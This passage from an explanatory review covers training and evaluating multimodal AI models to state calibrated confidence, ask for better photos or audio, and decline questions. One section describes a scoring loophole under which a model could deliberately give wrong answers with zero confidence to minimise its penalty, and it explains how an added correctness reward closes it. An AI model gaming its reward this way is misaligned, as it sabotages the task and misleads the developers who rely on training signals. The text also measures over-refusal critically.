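Models rarely ask for help on their own. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pictures that hid the answer. In one scenario, toy blocks cover an object, and the model can name the object, decline to answer or ask the user to move the blocks. If it asks, it gets a picture that shows more of the object.

In the scenario where blocks hid objects, GPT-5.2 never asked anyone to move the blocks and named none of the objects. Across all seven scenarios, it answered correctly 25 percent of the time. That average drops to about 13 percent without the scenario that used closely cropped photos, where it got 94 percent right almost without asking. On average, the models were over 60 percent less accurate than when they received the clear view from the start.

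Hints such as "rotating the object could provide a more informative view" led to more requests but only small gains in accuracy. Including the earlier conversation also led to more requests but lowered accuracy, which is a concern because chatbots normally keep the conversation. Some small, old models asked more often than large ones, but De Min and colleagues found that the small models did so because they abstained less, not because they understood the problem better. The scoring counts an honest "I don't know" as a failure, so the results measure whether models ask but not whether they notice that information is missing.

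Developers can have software trigger a request for better input whenever confidence is low, instead of relying on the model to produce one. The request should also be specific. In an example from *VIAssist* (2024), GPT-4V was asked how to retake a photo that had missed part of a sign. It told a blind user to check the frame and review the picture afterwards, which is little help to someone who can't see the frame or the picture.

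Telling the user which way to move the camera is harder. *Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill on 821 questions with photos taken by blind people. The model must choose a direction, leave the camera where it is or recognise that moving it won't help. The best model, which had extra training, scored 3 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. Software can handle simple faults without this skill. It can ask for more light when it measures low brightness, or ask the user to repeat a word when speech is faint.

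Blind and low-vision participants in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) wanted advice on lighting before taking a photo, on camera angle while taking it, and on any faults afterwards. Some worried that such guidance would be difficult for people with multiple disabilities, and the study urges developers to improve the models first. If a chatbot has asked once for better input without success, it should give its best hedged answer or abstain instead of asking again.

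### Turning a score into words

A confidence score helps most users only if it changes the wording of the reply. The thresholds below are an example for a low-risk question and assume that the score matches the actual chance that the reply is correct.

| Chance of being right | Reply |
|---|---|
| 90 percent or more | "That's ground cumin." |
| 60 to 89 percent | "It looks like cumin, but the label is in shadow." |
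| 30 to 59 percent | "It could be cumin or coriander. Can you bring the jar closer?" |
| Below 30 percent | "I can't read the label. Can you turn on a light?" |

The thresholds should rise with the harm a mistake could do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. For a medicine bottle, the chatbot should therefore ask for a better view in both middle rows.

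Raw scores seldom match the chance of being right. In the audio tests by Olvera and colleagues, when at least 12 of 16 replies agreed, the answer was right about 67 percent of the time, which belongs in the second row of the table. To set the thresholds, a developer can sort labelled answers by score and find where accuracy crosses 90, 60 and 30 percent. If 80 of 100 answers in a group are right, the 95 percent interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent, which is below the 90 percent needed for the top row. The developer should repeat this for dark pictures and noisy sound, since temperature scaling fitted on clean photos made overconfidence worse on dark ones.

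The software should then choose the row and pass the matching wording to the model, because audio models became less accurate when they received their own uncertainty scores and had to revise their answers. It should also supply the reason for the hedge. For example, the reply can mention the shadow if the software has measured low light. When the software has found no fault in the input, "It looks like cumin, but I'm not certain" is safer than letting the model make up an explanation.

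## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A developer who can retrain a model can reward it for stating the right level of confidence. Ordinary training rewards right answers and a confident tone. Even OmniVChat-RL, which greatly improved Qwen3-Omni's replies about absent objects, does not reward calibrated confidence. Most methods that do so started with text models and use the Brier score. Other methods teach a model when to decline to answer, or change how it learns so that its internal confidence is more accurate.

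### Why honest confidence scores best

The Brier score can serve as a penalty during training as well as a measure in a test. The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The second is 0 only when q equals p, so stating any other number increases the model's penalty.

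Suppose a model reads spice labels in shadow and gets 60 percent right. If it states a confidence of 0.6 for each label, the expected squared-error penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If it states 0.9, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Stating 0.3 also gives a penalty of 0.33, because understating confidence is penalized as much as overstating it by the same amount.

Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, then for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1. The best policy would then be to claim certainty about any answer more likely right than wrong.

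The Brier penalty also rewards distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. Suppose half the labels are legible, and the model reads 95 percent of those correctly but only 25 percent of the rest. Stating 0.6 every time is well calibrated and gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.95 for the legible labels and 0.25 for the rest gives about 0.12. The model can learn the better policy only if its internal states differ between the two kinds of photo. Internal confidence hardly fell on Ferdous's darkest food photos, so this kind of reward might not have helped much there.

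### Rewarding the answer as well

A Brier penalty by itself has a loophole. If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, the penalty is 0, which beats the 0.24 for an honest attempt at a shadowed label. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The honest attempt now earns 0.36 and the deliberate mistake earns 0. Because p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

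The logarithmic penalty also favours honesty, since its minimum is at the true probability, but it doesn't work here because it has no upper limit. In the same example, the honest attempt would score 0.60 − 0.67, or about −0.07, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, to train the text model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They weakened the evidence in two-thirds of the examples by leaving out one or both of these paragraphs. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version rewarded only for right answers. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

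| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets (%) | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other sets, the error was 0.21, about half that of the original model but still large for anyone who wants to act on the model's stated confidence. Rewarding only right answers made calibration on those sets worse than before training.

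The trained model also wrote an analysis of its own doubts before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, its ECE on the training task rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its replies were less than half as long, which would suit a live conversation. The version rewarded only for right answers had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked for the same analysis, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

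Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model produces. If every attempt states 90 or 95 percent, training never rewards 30 percent, even when it would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first training the model on examples with confidence levels spread across the whole range. This could matter for image models, since those Borszukovszki and colleagues tested mostly stated 80 to 100 percent.

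### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about a picture can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about it, and a single confidence score doesn't show which is more likely. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained models to give two scores. The model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and then rates its confidence in the description and in the reasoning separately, each from 0 to 10.

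The method combines the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by their harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning).

If a model gives 0.3 for reading a label and 0.9 for its reasoning, the combined confidence is their harmonic mean, 0.45, rather than their ordinary average, 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so sound reasoning can't make up for a label the model could barely read. The combined number isn't the probability that both steps are right, which would be 0.27 if the two kinds of error were independent. The Brier penalty applies to the combined number, so training can bring it into line with accuracy even if neither part is a true probability.

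The visual rating needs a target of its own, but the training data have no labels for whether a description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate this from the model's token probabilities. They hide 80 percent of the picture and measure how much the probabilities in the description change. They also measure the entropy of those probabilities with the full picture, which is high when the model is torn between different words. The estimate is

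visual certainty = ln(change from hiding the picture) − ln(entropy).

If hiding the picture changes the probabilities by 0.8 and the entropy is 0.2, the visual certainty is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the change is 0.1 and the entropy is 0.4, the visual certainty is about −1.39. The method rescales these values to between 0 and 1 by comparing them with others in the same training batch, then penalises the squared difference between each rescaled value and the model's visual rating.

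When a reply scores lower than other attempts at the same question, training also adjusts the penalty on each token of the reply's description. The penalty is up to 10 percent larger for tokens with low visual certainty and up to 10 percent smaller for those with high visual certainty.

The estimate is a rough substitute for real labels. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75. A model that consistently misreads blurred letters as "cloves" could get a high target, because its description depends on the picture and its entropy is low. The targets are also relative to the batch, so a description of average certainty gets 0.5 whether the batch's pictures were clear or dark. Only the penalty on the combined number links the ratings to right and wrong answers.

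Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 questions and tested them on 13 question sets, mostly maths and diagrams. The table gives averages over the 13 sets. For the smaller model, the strongest alternative was Damani and colleagues' method, applied to pictures.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 51.6 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Strongest alternative | 70.4 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
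| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Strongest alternative | 73.1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The alternative is the fairer comparison, because any training on such questions raised accuracy a great deal. VL-Calibration still improved both calibration and discrimination over it. Asking for two numbers was not enough, since without a separate visual target the smaller model's ECE was 0.164, almost the same as with one number. Adding the visual target cut it to 0.121, and adjusting the penalties on individual tokens cut it further to 0.098.

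The gain was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.335 after training, hardly better than the alternative's 0.340.

In the test most relevant to weak evidence, Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of maths questions. The smaller model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 before training, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after VL-Calibration. With one confidence number instead of two, it fell from 0.94 to 0.53. However, a missing picture is about the most obvious gap possible, and the study didn't test dark or blurred pictures.

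### Whether confidence depends on the written reasoning

Five months later, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence often hardly changes when someone replaces the description, reasoning or answer it is supposed to rate, and that VL-Calibration makes this more common.

In their first test, they kept the picture and question the same, replaced one part of the model's written reply with a different version, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence rating before and after. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (completely different) and counted 0.1 or less as hardly any change. The table shows how often the probabilities hardly changed for the 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths questions.

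| Part replaced | Hardly any change, before training (%) | Hardly any change, after VL-Calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

The effect of training was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the figure for descriptions went from 64–73 to 70–79 percent.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues blocked the model from accessing everything it had written before the confidence rating. If the rating summed up the written reply, blocking the reply should have lowered confidence, at least when the reply was sound. In the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking lowered average confidence by about 8 percentage points before VL-Calibration training and raised it by about 2 points afterward.

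The third test used phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57 percent of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's replies. The researchers cut each reply off just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence, and asked for a confidence rating both times. The two ratings differed by no more than 2 percentage points in about half of the cases, and the second did not tend to be lower. A reply can therefore contain several of these phrases and still end with high confidence.

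These findings are compatible with the improvement in calibration, which Yang and colleagues accept. The picture and question remained available in every test, so a model could accurately estimate its chance of being right from how clear the picture is and how hard the question looks, without consulting its own text. Replacing the reasoning while keeping the answer also doesn't change whether that answer is right, so it is partly appropriate for overall confidence to stay stable.

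These results undermine the claim that the two ratings show where an error came from. The visual rating is supposed to judge the description, so it should fall when someone swaps in a false one. The first test may understate such falls, because it averaged the changes in the visual and reasoning ratings. But in another test, which paired good versions with deliberately flawed ones, the trained models gave the good version only 5 to 7 percentage points more confidence on average, and the untrained models 6 to 8. A chatbot shouldn't tell a user "I can read the label, but I'm unsure about the rest" based on these two ratings.

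Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty, without checking what it saw in a particular picture. In the test with missing pictures, confidence fell sharply even though the questions stayed the same, which is evidence that confidence does not depend on the question alone. Neither study covers the range between a clear picture and none, which is where a dim shelf falls.

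### Teaching audio models to decline

AnchorPrompt, published by Mousavi and colleagues in October 2026, teaches a model when to decline without changing its weights. It adds eight learned vectors to the model's input, between the vectors for the sound and those for the question. They work like a short instruction, except that training sets their numbers directly and they need not correspond to words. For Audio Flamingo 3, training adjusted 28,672 numbers, less than 0.001 percent of the model's size, and took under three hours on one graphics processor.

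The unmodified model first answers each training question using the clean recording. The researchers then damage the recording and train the vectors towards one of two targets. If the signal-to-noise ratio is at least −10 decibels, or up to 80 percent of the recording is silenced, the target is the model's own answer to the clean recording. If the recording is completely silent, or the ratio is −20 decibels (noise with 100 times the power of the original sound), the target is "cannot determine". The method needs no labelled answers, but it preserves the mistakes the model makes on clean recordings.

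The table shows the percentage of questions that each model still answered when the recording was silent, and the percentage it declined when the recording was clean. Each range covers three sets of multiple-choice questions. "Instruction" means a written prompt with rules for when to answer and when to reply "cannot determine".

| Model | Answered on silence, original | Answered on silence, instruction | Answered on silence, AnchorPrompt | Declined on clean audio, original | Declined on clean audio, instruction | Declined on clean audio, AnchorPrompt |
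|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100 | 99.8–100 | 0.3–6.7 | 0 | 0–0.3 | 0–0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36–73 | 17–48 | 0–0.5 | 3–16 | 16–33 | 0–0.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 17–39 | 17–40 | 0–0.1 | 7–13 | 8–15 | 0 |

Permission to abstain had almost no effect on Audio Flamingo 3, and it made Qwen2.5-Omni decline more questions about clean recordings too. The learned vectors made all three models decline to answer when the audio was silent, while they still answered nearly every question about clean recordings. Under the strongest noise, the models still answered 3 to 13 percent of the questions.

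However, silence and the strongest noise were both in the training data. As Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore show only that the models learned to decline under those two conditions, which doesn't establish that they can detect missing evidence in general. The researchers also tested echo, which was new to the models. In seven of nine comparisons, the models kept the answers they gave for clean audio more often than before training. But echo removes little of the evidence, so this test doesn't show whether the models would decline when an unfamiliar fault, such as a loud crowd, drowns out the answer.

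The targets also teach the models to be sure in some cases where they shouldn't be, because the method sets each target by the amount of damage alone. Whether the evidence survives depends on the question and on which part of the clip is damaged. If the question is which animal makes a sound and the clip contains one short bark, silencing 80 percent of the clip may remove the bark entirely, but the target is still "dog". A developer could adapt the method by checking which damaged clips people can still answer and using "cannot determine" for the rest. Neither version would teach a model to say "probably a dog", because every target is either a plain answer or a refusal.

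The same training made the models much harder to mislead with text. When the prompt stated a false belief about what the recording contained, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on one test rose from 37 percent before training to 80 percent after. The training data included false statements of this kind.

### Teaching video models to reject a question

A video model may correctly reply that there is no cat in a clip and then name the cat's breed when asked. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, trained three older video models to stop doing this. They changed an object, a property or a relation between objects in written descriptions of videos. GPT-4 then wrote a question that fitted the false description and a reply explaining why the question couldn't be answered from the real video. The training set had 30,000 such questions and 30,000 ordinary ones.

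The study compared two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a target reply. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely than the worse one. Before training, none of the models recognised any of the unanswerable test questions as unanswerable. The table shows how often each model declined these questions after training, and how often it declined an answerable question that it had previously answered correctly.

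| Model | Unanswerable declined, fine-tuning (%) | Unanswerable declined, DPO (%) | Right answers lost to refusal, fine-tuning (%) | Right answers lost to refusal, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 66 | 59 | 50 | 14 |
| VideoChat2 | 85 | 71 | 25 | 9 |
| VLM-RLAIF | 67 | 64 | 10 | 8 |

DPO was a better choice than fine-tuning for these models. It led to somewhat fewer correct refusals but preserved far more of the right answers, especially for Video-LLaVA, which lost half of them under fine-tuning.

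Yoon and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training, which first asks the model whether each thing mentioned in the question is in the video. It helped less than training did and made the evaluation six times as expensive.

These questions have false premises, but the videos are not dark or incomplete. A model that learns to reject a question about an absent cat may still guess at a label in shadow. The test also has no matched pairs. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different collections of videos, and a language model wrote all the unanswerable ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart by writing style or type of footage.

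### Training a range of weights

Fine-tuning on a small set of questions can make a model overconfident because it gives each weight a single value, even when many other values would fit the data nearly as well. Variational fine-tuning instead learns a mean and a spread for each weight. To answer a question, the developer can use the means alone, or sample several versions of the model from these distributions and average their predicted probabilities.

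In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) used this method on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on multiple-choice questions about marine mammal calls, the order and timing of sounds, and complex everyday recordings. Confidence was the probability the model gave the option it chose. The table gives averages over ten training runs, weighted by the number of questions in each set.

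| Fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Questions answerable with at most 5% errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.157 | 41.8 |
| Variational, average weights | 81.0 | 0.112 | 56.2 |
| Variational, eight versions | 81.0 | 0.095 | 58.4 |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the method. Rescaling might also have lowered the ordinary model's ECE, but the larger share of answerable questions means that confidence became a better indicator of mistakes. Most of the benefit came from the average weights, which add no computation to a reply. Drawing four or fewer versions could do worse than using the averages.

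On the hardest questions, which concerned the order and timing of sounds, the model with eight versions could answer only 25 percent while staying within the 5 percent error limit, up from 6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Chen measured internal confidence on recordings like those in training, without adding noise or removing the evidence.

### Checking a trained model

A model can learn to recognise the kinds of damage in its training data without learning anything about weak evidence, so the test should include at least one kind that was not used in training. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy images, rewarding a larger gap in internal confidence between the two. After training, the model's confidence also fell when they covered part of an image, changed the viewpoint or pixelated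 the image, changes that had hardly affected its confidence before. But its expected calibration error (ECE) on maths questions stayed above 0.62 in every condition, and with part of the image covered it fell only from 0.66 to 0.65.

The form of the reward may be part of the reason. It adds the model's confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, so the expected reward is (2p − 1) × confidence, where p is the probability that the answer is right. As with the plain-distance penalty, the model maximizes this reward by stating full confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Stated confidence can therefore respond to unseen damage and still be far too high, so the test has to measure both how confidence responds to damage and how well it matches accuracy.

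Whether the damage makes the model less accurate also matters. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) penalised a model unless it stated lower confidence for a damaged picture than for the clean one, and they required a larger drop for worse damage. A second penalty required higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones to the same question. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training with both penalties.

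| Pictures | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, both penalties (%) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.0 | 64.3 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Mild damage | 63.1 | 63.4 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Severe damage | 61.8 | 62.4 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Severe damage lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. ECE probably improved because the model was overconfident about every picture, so almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. AUROC at each level of damage would show whether confidence became more informative or just lower.

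Confidence on new material can sometimes be checked without labelled answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100 percent. A chatbot asked which spice is in a jar fails this check if it says "cumin" with 80 percent confidence in one reply and "cloves" with 70 percent in the next, because the total is 150 percent. Their trained model's totals stayed close to 100 percent on its training task but exceeded it on other kinds of question.

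Evaluations should measure over-refusal separately, ideally as Yoon and colleagues did, by the share of questions the model previously answered correctly but now declines. The overall refusal rate can hide this loss. The test set should include mildly damaged recordings, since a model trained to treat all damage as a warning may start to decline or hedge about labels it can still read. It should also include clean recordings that don't contain the answer, because a model trained to decline only on silence and heavy noise may answer questions about all of those.

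To measure how much confidence training reduces accuracy, a developer needs a second copy of the model trained on the same data without the confidence reward. If the developer compared against the untrained model instead, gains from the rest of the training would hide the loss. The loss can also depend on small choices in the training setup. When Cui and colleagues raised the weight of the damage penalty from 0.3 to 0.4, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 58.9 percent and calibration worsened. Training only on heavily damaged pictures also made both worse.

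Some losses in accuracy appear only on subjects outside the training. In a maths experiment, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse its doubts. This improved calibration and left maths accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without the examples. The accuracy test for a camera chatbot should therefore include clear pictures and clean sound from tasks not used in training.
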